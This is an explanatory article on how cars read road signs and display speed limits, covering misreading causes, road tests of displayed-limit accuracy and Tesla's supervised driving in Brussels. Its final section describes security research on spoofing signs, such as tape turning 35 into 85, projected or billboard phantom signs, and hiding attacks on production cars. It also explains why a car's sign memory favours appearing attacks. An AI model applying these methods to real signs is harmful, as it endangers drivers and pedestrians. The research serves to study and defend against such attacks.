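# Misread and Spoofed Road Signs in Cars Driven by People

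## How road signs reach the driver through the car

Many new cars show the current speed limit on the dashboard. The number comes from a camera that reads road signs, a stored map, or both, and it is sometimes wrong. Traffic sign recognition (TSR) uses a camera to detect road signs and identify what they mean. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) works out the speed limit, displays it, and warns the driver or slows the car when the car exceeds it. The *posted limit* is the one that legally applies on the road, and the *displayed limit* is the one the car shows. A *misreading* occurs when the displayed sign differs from the one that applies, whatever the cause. *Spoofing* means deliberately making the car show false information.

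The earliest systems had no camera and looked up the car's satellite position in a stored map, so they could not detect temporary signs at roadworks. Opel offered the first car with a sign-reading camera, the Insignia, in 2008, according to Shah's *Traffic sign recognition explained*. Legislation has since made the technology common. The European Union required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in new vehicle types from July 2022 and in all new cars, vans, buses and lorries from July 2024, according to *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025), a guideline from an industry association for traffic information. At the time of the guideline, the United States had no federal requirement, and California's governor had vetoed a state one in 2024.

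The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the technical rules for Europe. It defines the "applicable speed limit" separately from the "perceived speed limit", which is the limit the car's equipment has worked out, so the law allows for the two to differ.

### From the roadside to the dashboard

A camera behind the windscreen, typically near the rear-view mirror, scans the road ahead, according to *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)* (Menon, 2026). *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023) outlines a typical sequence in which software separates the image by colour, selects the regions where a sign may be, and classifies each one with a neural network. The car registers no sign if the software fails to find it, and a sign with the wrong meaning if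 the classification fails.

The European Commission requires the car to have the new limit no later than 2 seconds after it passes the sign. This deadline applies only if the sign is undamaged and uncovered, the camera had a clear view of it for at least 1 second, and there is no fog, heavy rain, snow or blinding sun. A car entering a 30 km/h zone at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in 2 seconds, so a system that meets the deadline may still show 50 for the first 28 metres of the zone. A driver who waits for the display to change before braking therefore brakes too late.

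The software also has to settle whether the sign applies to this car.

- **Lane or road.** A sign beside a motorway exit may concern only the exit. *SignEye* (2024), a computer-vision paper, adds a step that assigns each sign to the car's own lane or road, a connection that earlier sign-reading methods did not make.
- **Vehicle.** In the European Commission's catalogue of signs, a Czech sign for 130 km/h means 130 for a car and 80 for a heavy lorry.
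- **Time and conditions.** Where a national limit changes with the weather, the hour or a trailer, the system may assume the most common case.

Some signs set a speed limit without showing a number. The sign at the edge of a Belgian town normally means 50 km/h, but in part of the country it means 30. The catalogue requires a system to show 30 only if it can tell which region it is in, so a car that complies fully with the rules can show 50 where the limit is 30.

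The software then compares the camera's reading with the map, which supplies a limit when no sign is in view or when the limit depends on the type of road. In the preamble to the regulation, the European Commission calls the combination of camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps the most reliable. It also wants a real numerical sign to take precedence over any other information in the car. This makes sense at roadworks, where the sign is newer than the map. But if the camera has misread the sign, the software may discard a correct limit from the map.

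Maps also go out of date. ISO (2023), the international standards organisation, notes that electronic and temporary signs are becoming more common and that map databases do not yet contain some changed limits. European rules require carmakers to offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. The map company HERE (2018) described a faster method, in which cars report the signs they pass and three reports within 24 hours are enough to change a limit. Requiring three reports keeps one car's misreading out of the map, but it would not stop an error that many cars make at the same sign.

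The driver then sees the result on the speedometer or as a small picture of a sign. If the car has no reliable limit and shows an assumed one, it must display a question mark beside the number. When the car exceeds the displayed limit, an ISA system may flash the display and then sound a tone or push back through the accelerator pedal. Other ISA systems cut engine power until the speed falls to the limit, and the driver can override them by pressing the accelerator harder.

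Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the car ahead, can use the same reading. Kia's 2026 manual for its Tasman pickup describes two versions. With *Changing set speed*, an arrow prompts the driver to adopt the new limit. With *Auto set speed change*, once the driver has chosen a set speed equal to the limit, the system updates it without a prompt when the limit changes, but only on roads with limits above 70 km/h.

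### The wireless route

A car can also receive a sign's content as data, without using a camera. A specification from ISO (2016), reconfirmed in 2025, covers messages that match what a roadside or electronic sign would display.

Mobilidata's *UC 1*, the technical description of a programme in Flanders, uses the example of a motorway where overhead gantries lower the limit from 120 to 90 and then to 70 km/h. A message gives the status of each lane at each gantry. The message also defines an awareness zone before the first gantry, where the driver gets advance notice, and a relevance zone after it, where the limit applies. The relevance zone ends at the next gantry, or after 750 metres if there is none. In an American design that Iteris hosts, roadworks and emergency vehicles can also transmit signs to nearby cars, so a temporary site needs no fixed equipment.

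Sign data sent to the car is unaffected by glare, dirt or bent signs, but it can still be wrong or late. The Flemish targets for changing limits are 98% correctness and a delay of at most 5 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h covers 167 metres. Where the permanent and temporary limits differ, Mobilidata tells service providers to use the lower one. This filters out many limits that are wrongly high but lets through those that are wrongly low, such as a permanent limit that the road authority has since raised.

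### Assistants that can look at a sign

Vision-language models, AI systems that take in images and answer in words, could in principle explain any sign to a driver. The nearest thing to a product in 2026 is a demonstration. Volvo Cars' *Hey Google, can I park here?* presents Google's Gemini model using the cameras of the electric EX60 to interpret parking signs and answer questions about a sign the car has just passed. InsideEVs' *The Volvo EX60 Can 'See' The World And Chat With You* notes that the system had not yet been released to the public. 24.KG's *Google встроила нейросеть Gemini в камеру электромобиля* reports that the camera comes on only after the driver asks a question, and that the spoken answer comes after a noticeable delay. Finance.ua's *Volvo позволит Gemini «видеть» дорогу через камеру авто* reports a planned release at the end of 2026, possibly of a test version. Amazon's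 *Alexa+ teams with NVIDIA on in-car AI assistants* announces a comparable system for carmakers to evaluate in early 2027, but does not mention road signs.

*SignReasoner* (2026) tested several such models on complex traffic signs without giving them any special training, and the best described 68% of the signs correctly. These were openly available models from 2025, so newer ones probably do better. An assistant of this kind poses a different risk from a permanent display, because a driver who asks about a sign has usually noticed it already.

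### Causes of misreading

Carmakers publish the conditions in which their systems go wrong. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* lists 29 circumstances in which the system may miss a sign, recognise it late or get it wrong, and several more in which it may show a false limit or a sign that does not exist. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* is about as long. Most entries fall under five causes. The last column is an inference from how each error works.

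| Cause | Conditions the carmakers list | Effect on the displayed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missed sign | Honda: low sun, bad weather, dirt in front of the camera, a sign on a bend, high speed. Kia: a distant sign, weak headlights, the first 15 seconds after starting | The old limit stays: too high after a reduction, too low after an increase |
| Wrong value | Honda: blurred figures, electronic signs, extra plates for time, weather or vehicle type. Kia: a minimum-speed sign that the system misreads | Either direction; usually too low with a minimum-speed sign |
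| Sign for another road | Honda: a sign at an exit or a side road. Kia: a sign between diverging roads or on a nearby road | Usually too low on the main road, too high on the slower one |
| Outdated map | Kia: errors in navigation data, new roads, roadworks | Usually too high at roadworks, either direction elsewhere |
| Object mistaken for a sign | Honda: signboards and structures of similar colour or shape. Kia: a sign attached to another vehicle | Either direction |

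Honda's list includes tyres of the wrong size, a heavy load in the boot and a trailer, presumably because each can tilt the car and its camera. Shah adds two cases from Australia. One is school zones, where the camera may read the number correctly but the software does not determine whether the limit applies at that hour. The other is speed signs on the backs of buses.

Neither manual gives the frequency of misreadings, so road tests are needed to show whether they happen daily or yearly. Anyone who tampers with signs on purpose can exploit the same weak points, by making a real sign undetectable or by presenting a false one.

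### Too high and too low

When the displayed limit is too high, the system can give a *missed warning*, meaning it doesn't alert a driver who is speeding. When the displayed limit is too low, it can give a *false warning* to a driver who is within the posted limit. Drivers notice false warnings because the system flashes and beeps. Missed warnings produce no signal, so owner complaints probably under-count them.

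The quiet kind is also the more dangerous for people outside the car. Suppose the display shows 40 km/h where the limit is 30, and the driver follows it. Kinetic energy is ½*mv*², so it grows with the square of the speed:

(40 / 30)² = 16 / 9 ≈ 1.78

The brakes must remove all of that energy, so with the same braking force the braking distance also grows by a factor of 1.78. With hard braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 5.0 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 8.8 metres from 40 km/h. A reaction time of one second adds 8.3 and 11.1 metres respectively, for totals of 13.3 and 19.9 metres. At the point where the slower car has stopped, the faster one is still travelling at about 35 km/h.

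A missed sign can produce a larger gap between the displayed limit and the actual one. The car that misses the 30 km/h sign in the earlier example still shows 50, and the squared ratio of those speeds, (50 / 30)², is 2.78. Van der Laan and colleagues cite a European Transport Safety Council estimate that a collision at 50 km/h is five times as likely to kill a pedestrian as one at 30 km/h.

### Routes to harm

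A wrong number on a dashboard hurts nobody until someone or something acts on it. This can happen in three ways.

A driver who missed the real sign, or saw it but doubts their own memory, trusts the speed limit on the dashboard and drives by it. If that limit is too high, the calculation above shows the result. If it is too low, the driver goes slower than necessary, which can still matter in fast traffic.

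**The warning distracts or annoys.** The European Commission says it requires carmakers to use suitable technology and make updates accessible so that false warnings don't distract or overload drivers. Van der Laan and colleagues describe a slower effect, in which incorrect alerts encourage drivers to switch the system off completely and so lose the correct alerts too. Under the European rules, ISA comes back on each time the driver starts the car, so an annoyed driver has to switch it off on every trip.

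**The car changes speed by itself.** An ISA system with speed control may slow the car at up to 3 m/s². If it took a 60 km/h exit sign to apply to a motorway with a limit of 110, it could slow the car from 110 to 60 in under 5 seconds, with other traffic close behind. The driver can override it, but has to understand what is happening first. Cruise control that follows signs can also set the speed too high. Kia's automatic version would presumably raise the set speed if it read a limit as higher than it is, although its 70 km/h threshold should prevent this on most streets where people walk.

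### What changes when a person decides

Carlton and Eshete describe traffic sign recognition (TSR) as ranging from showing a sign on the dashboard in cars with little automation to responding to it in highly automated cars. In highly automated cars, a misreading directly affects the car's behaviour unless another part of the software catches it. A person at the wheel can check the reading independently by looking at the real sign at the roadside.

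European regulators rely on drivers to check the signs themselves. The European Commission treats ISA as a best-effort aid and holds the driver responsible for obeying the limit, even when a sign is missing, vandalised or manipulated. Kia tells owners the same. But this check works only if drivers keep looking at signs, and they have less reason to look when the display is usually right.

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, met this problem long before cars read signs. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, Lee and See describe how the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who did the reverse, rejecting automatic controllers and so undermining their potential benefits. Parasuraman and Riley had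 named the two failures in *Humans and Automation* in 1997, and the field still uses their terms. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it or to make biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or rejection of automation that would have helped.

For road signs, *over-reliance* means following the system, or waiting for it, when checking the road would have shown that it was wrong. If a tree hides the real sign and the car shows an old limit, a driver who follows the display has not over-relied on it, because checking the road would not have revealed the error. *Under-reliance* means ignoring or switching off a system that would have helped.

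Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. A driver who distrusts the display may still follow it in heavy traffic, having no attention to spare for signs. Another driver may think the display is accurate but switch it off because of the noise. A survey that asks drivers whether they trust the system therefore does not measure whether they rely on it.

Trust can also be wrong in more than one way. *Calibration* is how well a person's trust matches what the system can do. Too much trust is called overtrust, and too little is called distrust. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when the system's ability changes. A driver who trusts the display equally on an empty motorway and in roadworks has poor resolution, even if their overall level of trust is about right. The car does little to help drivers adjust their trust. A warning light must come on when the system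 detects a fault such as a blocked camera, and the question mark flags an assumed limit, but an ordinary misreading triggers neither, so it is a *silent failure*, one that gives the driver no sign of a problem. To know when to doubt the number, the driver has to remember the conditions in the manual and recognise them on the road.

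## Road tests of how often the displayed speed limit is wrong

Measuring how often the displayed limit is wrong means driving past many signs and comparing the display with the actual limit on the road. European law requires such a test before a new type of car can go on sale, and independent testers have recently run their own with stricter scoring.

### The European pass mark

The European Commission requires an ISA system to display the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance driven in a test on public roads, and for at least 80% of the distance on each of three road types: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways and other fast divided roads. This share of distance is called *distance-based accuracy*.

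The drive is 400 km long, though the testers may stop after 300 km if the score has settled. Each road type makes up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance is driven in the dark. A car can be wrong for 40 km of a full-length drive and still pass. If a quarter of the route is urban, the car can be wrong on a fifth of the urban distance and still pass, as long as it is right on about 93% of the rest.

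The regulation sets the two-second deadline for separate tests, not for this drive, though news reports often attach it to the drive. In one of these tests, the testers choose at least three different numerical signs, both ordinary and electronic, and put them up where the car's map does not have them. Another test covers signs without a number. The European Commission forbids combining the numerical-sign test with the 400 km drive. On the drive, the testers check only that the display changes within a reasonable distance of the point where the new limit starts. They therefore have to time the car's response only to a handful of clean signs, not to every change of limit along the route.

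The test drive is also less demanding than everyday driving. The carmaker agrees the route with the testers and the approval authority, and the testers may accept the carmaker's own data for parts of it. The accuracy requirement has the same exemptions for sign condition and weather as the two-second deadline. Distance driven also counts as correct if the display matches the response listed for the sign in the official catalogue, even where the legal limit is different. A car can therefore score as correct when it shows 50 km/h after a Belgian town sign that means 30 km/h.

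The European Commission's 2020 draft also contained a requirement for *event-based accuracy*, the share of limit changes after which the car displays the correct limit. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, asked for 99% on signs that show a number and 95% on signs that do not, as well as 95% by distance. It argued that cars might do significantly worse on real roads than in the approval test, because only signs in good condition would automatically count towards the score. ETSC also wanted residential areas to make up at least 30% of the urban distance, on a route that passed at least one school. The final regulation requires 90% accuracy by distance and has no event-based requirement or minimum for residential areas.

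### Three cars on British roads

In June 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation that rates cars for insurers, published results for an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5. Its team drove the three cars for more than three weeks and a little over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 km), according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. The engineers scored each car by distance, as the European test does, and also recorded whether it displayed the new limit at every change. They ignored delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, so those delays do not account for the low scores at changes of limit.

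| Car | Distance-based accuracy | Event-based accuracy | Changes followed by a wrong limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | About 1 in 4 |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% | About 1 in 6 |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% | About 1 in 10 |

All three cars exceed the European threshold of 90% by distance. Yousif Al-Ani, the engineer who leads this work at Thatcham, told Auto Express that the minimum should probably be 90% by event. The BMW narrowly meets that standard, and the other two cars do not.

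The BMW made the fewest errors, but Al-Ani said they were much larger than the Tesla's, which were usually 10 mph too high or too low. Even a 10 mph error matters in a town, because a driver who follows a display of 40 mph in a 30 mph street lengthens the braking distance by the same factor as one who drives at 40 km/h instead of 30. The Tesla had trouble with LED signs and in the countryside, where its map data was poorer. Both problems match causes of error that the carmakers themselves list.

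All three cars at times displayed limits that do not exist in UK law, and Thatcham's team saw 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph more than once. A driver can dismiss a 100 mph limit without having seen the sign, but adaptive cruise control may act on it. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports Thatcham's warning that this can cause harsh braking or acceleration. Al-Ani wants cars to filter out such values, but that would not catch plausible errors, such as 40 in place of 30, which are more likely to mislead a driver.

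The press accounts do not give the number of limit changes, so the precision of the scores can only be estimated. If each car covered a third of the distance and met a new limit every 2 km, it passed about 1,200 changes. Chance alone would then move the MG's event score by only 2 or 3 percentage points either way, far less than the gap between the cars. The choice of cars and roads is a larger source of uncertainty, because Thatcham tested three models in one country and, according to Autocar, estimates that their systems represent 10% of those in new cars. The published scores also do not separate displayed limits that were too high from those that were too low.

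### Why the two scores diverge

A car can score well by distance and badly by event because long stretches with an unchanging limit make up most of the distance. For example, a 20 km drive on a 60 mph road might include 1 km through a village with a 30 mph limit. If the car misses the sign at the start of the village, it keeps showing 60 through the village and is right again once the village ends. It has shown the correct limit for 19 of 20 km, or 95%, which would pass the European test, but it has got one of the two limit changes wrong, for an event-based score of 50%.

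Thatcham's two scores together allow a rough estimate of how long an error lasts. Suppose that all the wrong distance follows a misread change. Let *L* be the average distance between changes, *e* the share of changes that go wrong, *w* the average distance for which the display then stays wrong, and *D* the distance-based accuracy. Over *N* changes the car covers *N* × *L*, and the wrong part of that distance is *N* × *e* × *w*. The distance-based score gives the same wrong part as (1 − *D*) × *N* × *L*. Setting the two equal and solving for *w* gives:

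*w* = (1 − *D*) ÷ *e* × *L*

The value of *L* on Thatcham's routes is unknown. As an illustration, a change every 2 km gives:

- **MG ZS:** 0.087 ÷ 0.257 × 2 km ≈ 680 m
- **BMW i5:** 0.0161 ÷ 0.097 × 2 km ≈ 330 m
- **Tesla Model Y:** 0.02 ÷ 0.174 × 2 km ≈ 230 m

At 30 mph, the MG would show the wrong limit for about 50 seconds after misreading a change in the limit, and the BMW for about 25. The Tesla makes more errors than the BMW but seems to correct them sooner. If the limit changed every kilometre, all three distances would halve.

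The formula assumes that every error starts where the limit changes, which is not quite true. A car that reads the sign for a motorway exit starts showing the wrong limit partway along a stretch where the limit stays the same. Such errors account for some of the distance driven with the wrong limit displayed, so the errors that do follow a change must be shorter on average than the formula suggests. Error lengths also vary widely around the average. One error may end at a repeater sign after 100 metres, and another may last the length of a village.

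The event-based score probably better reflects what matters to a driver, because the display is most useful just after the limit changes, when the driver has to decide whether to slow down. Someone who has been on the same road for ten minutes has usually settled on a speed and gains little from a correct number. On a 30 km commute with a change every 2 km, the MG would be wrong after about four of the 15 changes and the BMW after one or two. But the event-based score counts an error that lasts 100 metres the same as one that lasts 5 km.

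### Ratings for car buyers

Buyers can't easily see these differences. Euro NCAP, the independent European organisation that gives new cars their safety stars, had already rated the systems that Thatcham tested. Its engineers checked speed assistance on a 60-mile drive and on a test track, according to Autocar. They called the systems in the 2024 MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5, "adequate", although these were the worst and the best of Thatcham's three cars.

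Euro NCAP is now moving to a drive of about 1,200 miles in at least three European countries, with sensors inside and outside the car to record how its systems respond. A route of that length should include many more limit changes and more national variants of signs. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Assistance* (2026), the July 2026 test protocol, defines "intelligent" adaptive cruise control as a system that takes its set speed from the limit the car has worked out, with or without the driver's confirmation. In the United States, IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026), a draft test from an insurers' research institute, sets requirements for both the displayed limit and the warnings.

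### A car that drives by the wrong limit

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. If the car acts on a misreading, the driver has to catch the mistake. Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) presents a test of the system on low-speed streets by a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety.

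Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* reports that the team drove one new Model 3 for about 400 km over three days in July 2026, in dry weather. They set the car's permitted excess over the speed limit to zero. In the Brussels region they tested 29 stretches of road with a 30 km/h limit, some of them more than once.

The car exceeded 30 km/h on 16 of the 29 stretches, or 55%. Johanna.be gives its average speed in those cases as 44 km/h, but Auto.cz explains that this figure is the average of the highest speeds reached on each stretch. That speed is still dangerous on such a street. Johanna.be cites a World Health Organization estimate that a collision at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to kill a pedestrian as one at 30 km/h.

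The displayed limit was wrong on about 90% of the stretches, even more often than the car's speed was. So on at least a third of them, the car showed a wrong limit but stayed within the real one, perhaps because traffic or the street layout kept its speed down.

Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* describes many cases in which the Tesla's screen briefly showed the 30 km/h sign the car had just read, then changed to 50 a few seconds later with no new sign in between. The team also drove a Citroën C3 with ordinary sign recognition along the same stretches, and it showed 30 every time. So the signs were legible, and the Tesla's error arose after the camera had read them, when the software selected which limit applied. The European Commission wants a real numerical sign to take priority over other information at that step, and the Tesla seems to have done the reverse.

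Results were similar on other low-speed streets. In 12 residential zones with a 20 km/h limit, the car exceeded the limit in 5 and displayed too high a limit in two thirds of the 12. On six cycle streets, where the limit is 30 km/h and drivers may not overtake cyclists, it never displayed the correct limit. It tried to overtake cyclists several times, and the supervising driver had to stop some of the attempts. The group noted that the car was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists.

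This error is hard for a supervising driver to catch from inside the car. A driver who glances at the screen sees a speed of 44 and a limit of 50, and concludes that nothing is wrong. But the car is controlling its speed with the same wrong limit that the driver is using to check it. The driver can catch the mistake only by reading the roadside sign, which the car may have passed several seconds earlier.

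A car with this fault could still pass the European drive. Suppose 20 km of a 400 km route is in 30 km/h zones, and the car is wrong for 90% of that distance and right everywhere else. It is wrong for 18 km and scores 95.5% overall. If the route has 100 km of urban roads, the urban score is 82%, just above the 80% minimum. Under ETSC's proposal, at least 30 of those 100 km would be in residential areas. If the limit there was 30 km/h throughout, the car would be wrong for 27 km, score 73% on urban roads and fail. This helps explain how one Tesla could score nearly 98% by distance in Britain while another was wrong on nearly every 30 km/h street in Brussels, although the model, country and driving mode also differed.

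The test used one car with one software version on streets that a campaign group selected, so it cannot give an error rate for Tesla's system in general. But the car made the same mistake on about 26 of 29 stretches, so bad luck is unlikely to explain it. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that time-restricted limits such as school zones also caused the system trouble in a 100-day road test in Australia.

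Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment on the Belgian findings, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). Earlier in September, the company had published European data that it says show the system does not speed excessively and matches the surrounding traffic. EVwire reports that in those data, which covered 708 samples, 98% of the driving was at or below the median speed of traffic. Both sets of findings can be true, because Tesla's figure compares the car's speed with other traffic rather than with the posted limit. If most drivers do 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, a Tesla at 44 km/h is slower than the median but 14 km/h over the limit.

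Tesla also reports pass rates of 98.2% to 99.5% in more than 230,000 structured tests across six European cities, not including Brussels. On *Article 39*, its web page about this evidence, Tesla acknowledges that drivers choose where to switch the system on, which may skew comparisons with manual driving.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* mentions more than 1,000 test runs by RDW itself. RDW told Reuters that it would consider the Belgian report. The Flemish transport ministry, which had approved the system for Belgium, replied that the system learns over time and that the driver "remains 100% responsible". The Czech transport ministry had raised the matter of speed in June, before the Belgian test. According to Auto.cz, it pointed to a function that can adapt the car's maximum speed to surrounding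 traffic when the system has low confidence in the limit. The ministry later recognised the Dutch approval.

A European committee is due to discuss EU-wide approval of Tesla's driver assistance system on 15 December 2026, according to ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026), and a rejection would cancel the national approvals. The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must first make further safety changes, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026).

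### From a wrong display to a wrong speed

Thatcham's engineers and the Belgian team were looking for errors, so their drives cannot show whether an ordinary driver would have believed the display. An event error rate measures only how often the display could mislead a driver, who would also have to miss or forget the sign and then follow the number on the dashboard.

Suppose, for illustration, that a driver misses one sign in ten. If those misses were independent of the car's errors, an MG driver would miss the sign and be shown the wrong limit at about 2.6% of limit changes (0.1 × 0.257). Assuming independence probably understates the real share, because low sun or an overgrown hedge can hide the same sign from both the driver and the camera.

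Carmakers hold some data on ordinary drivers. The European Commission requires them to report how much driving is done with ISA switched on, and how much with the displayed limit observed or overridden. From July 2024, approval authorities had to pass on the combined figures at least every six months for two years. But carmakers do not have to report whether the displayed limit was correct, so the total for overridden limits includes both drivers who rightly ignore a false 50 on a motorway and drivers who are speeding.

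## Experiments that make a car show a false sign

The misreadings that Thatcham's engineers and the Belgian team found were accidental. Security researchers have tried to cause misreadings deliberately, mostly in one of two ways. A *hiding attack* stops the car from detecting a real sign, and an *appearing attack* makes it detect a sign that is not there. As with an accidental misreading, the driver sees either an old limit that should have changed or a new limit that no real sign shows. But an attacker can choose where the error happens and whether the displayed limit is too high or too low.

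### Tape on a 35 mph sign

The security company McAfee published the best-known test in February 2020, after 18 months of work. In the laboratory, its researchers used a webcam and their own sign-reading software to design stickers that made the software misread a stop sign as an "added lane" sign. Cars of the time did not act on stop signs, so the team switched to speed limit signs and tested them on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both had a camera system from Mobileye, whose cameras were then in more than 40 million vehicles.

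The stickers worked on the Teslas almost immediately, and a 35 mph sign appeared on the display as 85. The researchers then removed stickers to see how few they needed, and found that a single short strip of black tape was enough.

The wrong limit could also change the car's speed. In these models, a driver could double-tap a lever to start cruise control at the displayed limit. When the driver did this after passing the altered sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but McAfee says the driver braked well before the car reached 85. The tape did not appear to fool the newer Mobileye camera in a 2020 vehicle, though McAfee tested that camera very little. McAfee called the project "highly academic".

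A Mobileye spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that even a person would misread the altered sign as 85. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* also reports a statement from the company that it designed the system to assist a human driver, not to support autonomous driving.

Neither side reports testing whether the tape fools people. Electrek states that humans would read the sign correctly. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been altered, but they could have missed the alteration whether they read the sign as 35 or 85. A street with a 35 mph limit rarely looks like a road with an 85 mph limit, so a driver who misread the sign would have a reason to doubt it.

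Mobileye's two arguments also conflict, because a driver who is fooled by the tape is a poor safeguard against the camera's error. If the tape doesn't fool people, the camera made a mistake that a person would not have made. The argument about assistance is strongest for a car that only displays the number, because the driver still decides how fast to go. It is weaker for the Teslas, where the reading could set the speed once the driver double-tapped the lever.

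McAfee's researchers told The Register (2020) that a driver would probably notice the rapid acceleration and brake. That is plausible for an error of 50 mph, but in the laboratory the team had also made its own software read 35 as 45. A driver could easily miss a 10 mph error, which would still lengthen the braking distance by 65%.

### Signs made of light

In *MobilBye* (2019), researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel showed that an attacker can use a drone with a portable projector to spoof a sign without touching a real one. They tested this on the Mobileye 630 PRO, which informs the driver but does not steer, brake or accelerate. According to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, the drone projected a speed limit sign onto a building on a narrow university street, and the display in a passing Renault Captur changed from 30 to 90 km/h.

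The unit did not register signs of the wrong shape, but it registered signs of the wrong colour or size. An image lasting a tenth of a second could fool it, and the attack worked better in the late afternoon and at night than in bright light. Mobileye told Ars Technica that this was not spoofing, because it uses that term only for inputs that a human would not be expected to recognise as an attack. But a driver who is checking a mirror during that tenth of a second cannot recognise the projected sign as fake, because they see only the new number on the display.

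In 2020 the group hid its signs in video advertisements on a digital billboard. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues call such images "phantoms" and report that a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds made a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, stop in the middle of the road. The Mobileye 630 gave the driver false notifications. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), which summarises an article in *Wired*, instead gives 420 milliseconds for the Tesla and 125 for the Mobileye. Even in 420 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels only about 6 metres.

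*bAdvertisement* (2022) put the false sign in a printed advertisement instead of on a digital billboard, which operators can protect against hacking. A Mobileye 630 PRO classified it as a real sign. The paper also shows a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign, with no attacker involved.

### Four production cars

These demonstrations used one or two systems each, and most other attacks in the research literature had been tried only on academic software. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published hiding attacks on four production cars and reported the results in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference.

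Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the team does not identify the cars it tested, but it lists five models that include them: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. It used two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph limit. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which made five pairings of car and sign. The researchers could not see inside the cars' software, so they designed each attack against two publicly available detection programs and hoped it would also work on the cars. There were three attacks, each in two versions, which made 30 combinations across the five pairings.

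| Car | Sign | Combinations tried | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 |
| C2 | Stop | 6 | 2 |
| C2 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 |
| C3 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 |
| C4 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 |

The attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% when transferred to unfamiliar software. The other two combinations, both against C2's recognition of stop signs, succeeded in all three runs. None of the 18 combinations with a speed limit sign succeeded, which is the more relevant result for a driver who relies on the displayed limit.

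The team drove each combination only three times, so an attack that works half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of failing every run. With more runs, the light would have changed, and light strongly affects these attacks. The researchers also had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had published the code. In laboratory checks, two of their versions performed about as well as the originals and the third performed better.

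The low speed probably matters more. The tests started about 50 metres from the sign, on the roof of a car park with a 5 mph limit. At that speed the approach takes 22 seconds, instead of about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so the cameras had far longer than usual to find the sign. This favours the car, so the attacks might work better at normal speeds.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33% of cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate counts all sales by the five brands on the list, but the team tested only four of those brands, with one model from each. If Toyota was the untested brand, the share falls to about 19%, which still assumes that each brand uses the same system in all its cars.

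### Cars that remember a sign

The researchers looked into why so many attacks failed and found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory. They parked the car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign and waited for up to a minute. Then they drove past the spot where it had been. Every time, C2, C3 and C4 treated the sign as present until they had passed its position. These three include all the cars in the test that recognise speed limits.

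This memory changes the odds for an attacker. To hide a sign, the attack has to work at every moment when the camera could detect it, because one detection is enough for the car to store the sign. To create a false sign, the attack has to work only once. Suppose there are *m* such moments, and the attack succeeds at each with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

- probability of hiding a real sign = *p*ᵐ
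- probability of producing a false sign = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

If an approach has ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment hides the sign at all ten in only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of approaches. An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment produces a false sign at least once in 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of approaches.

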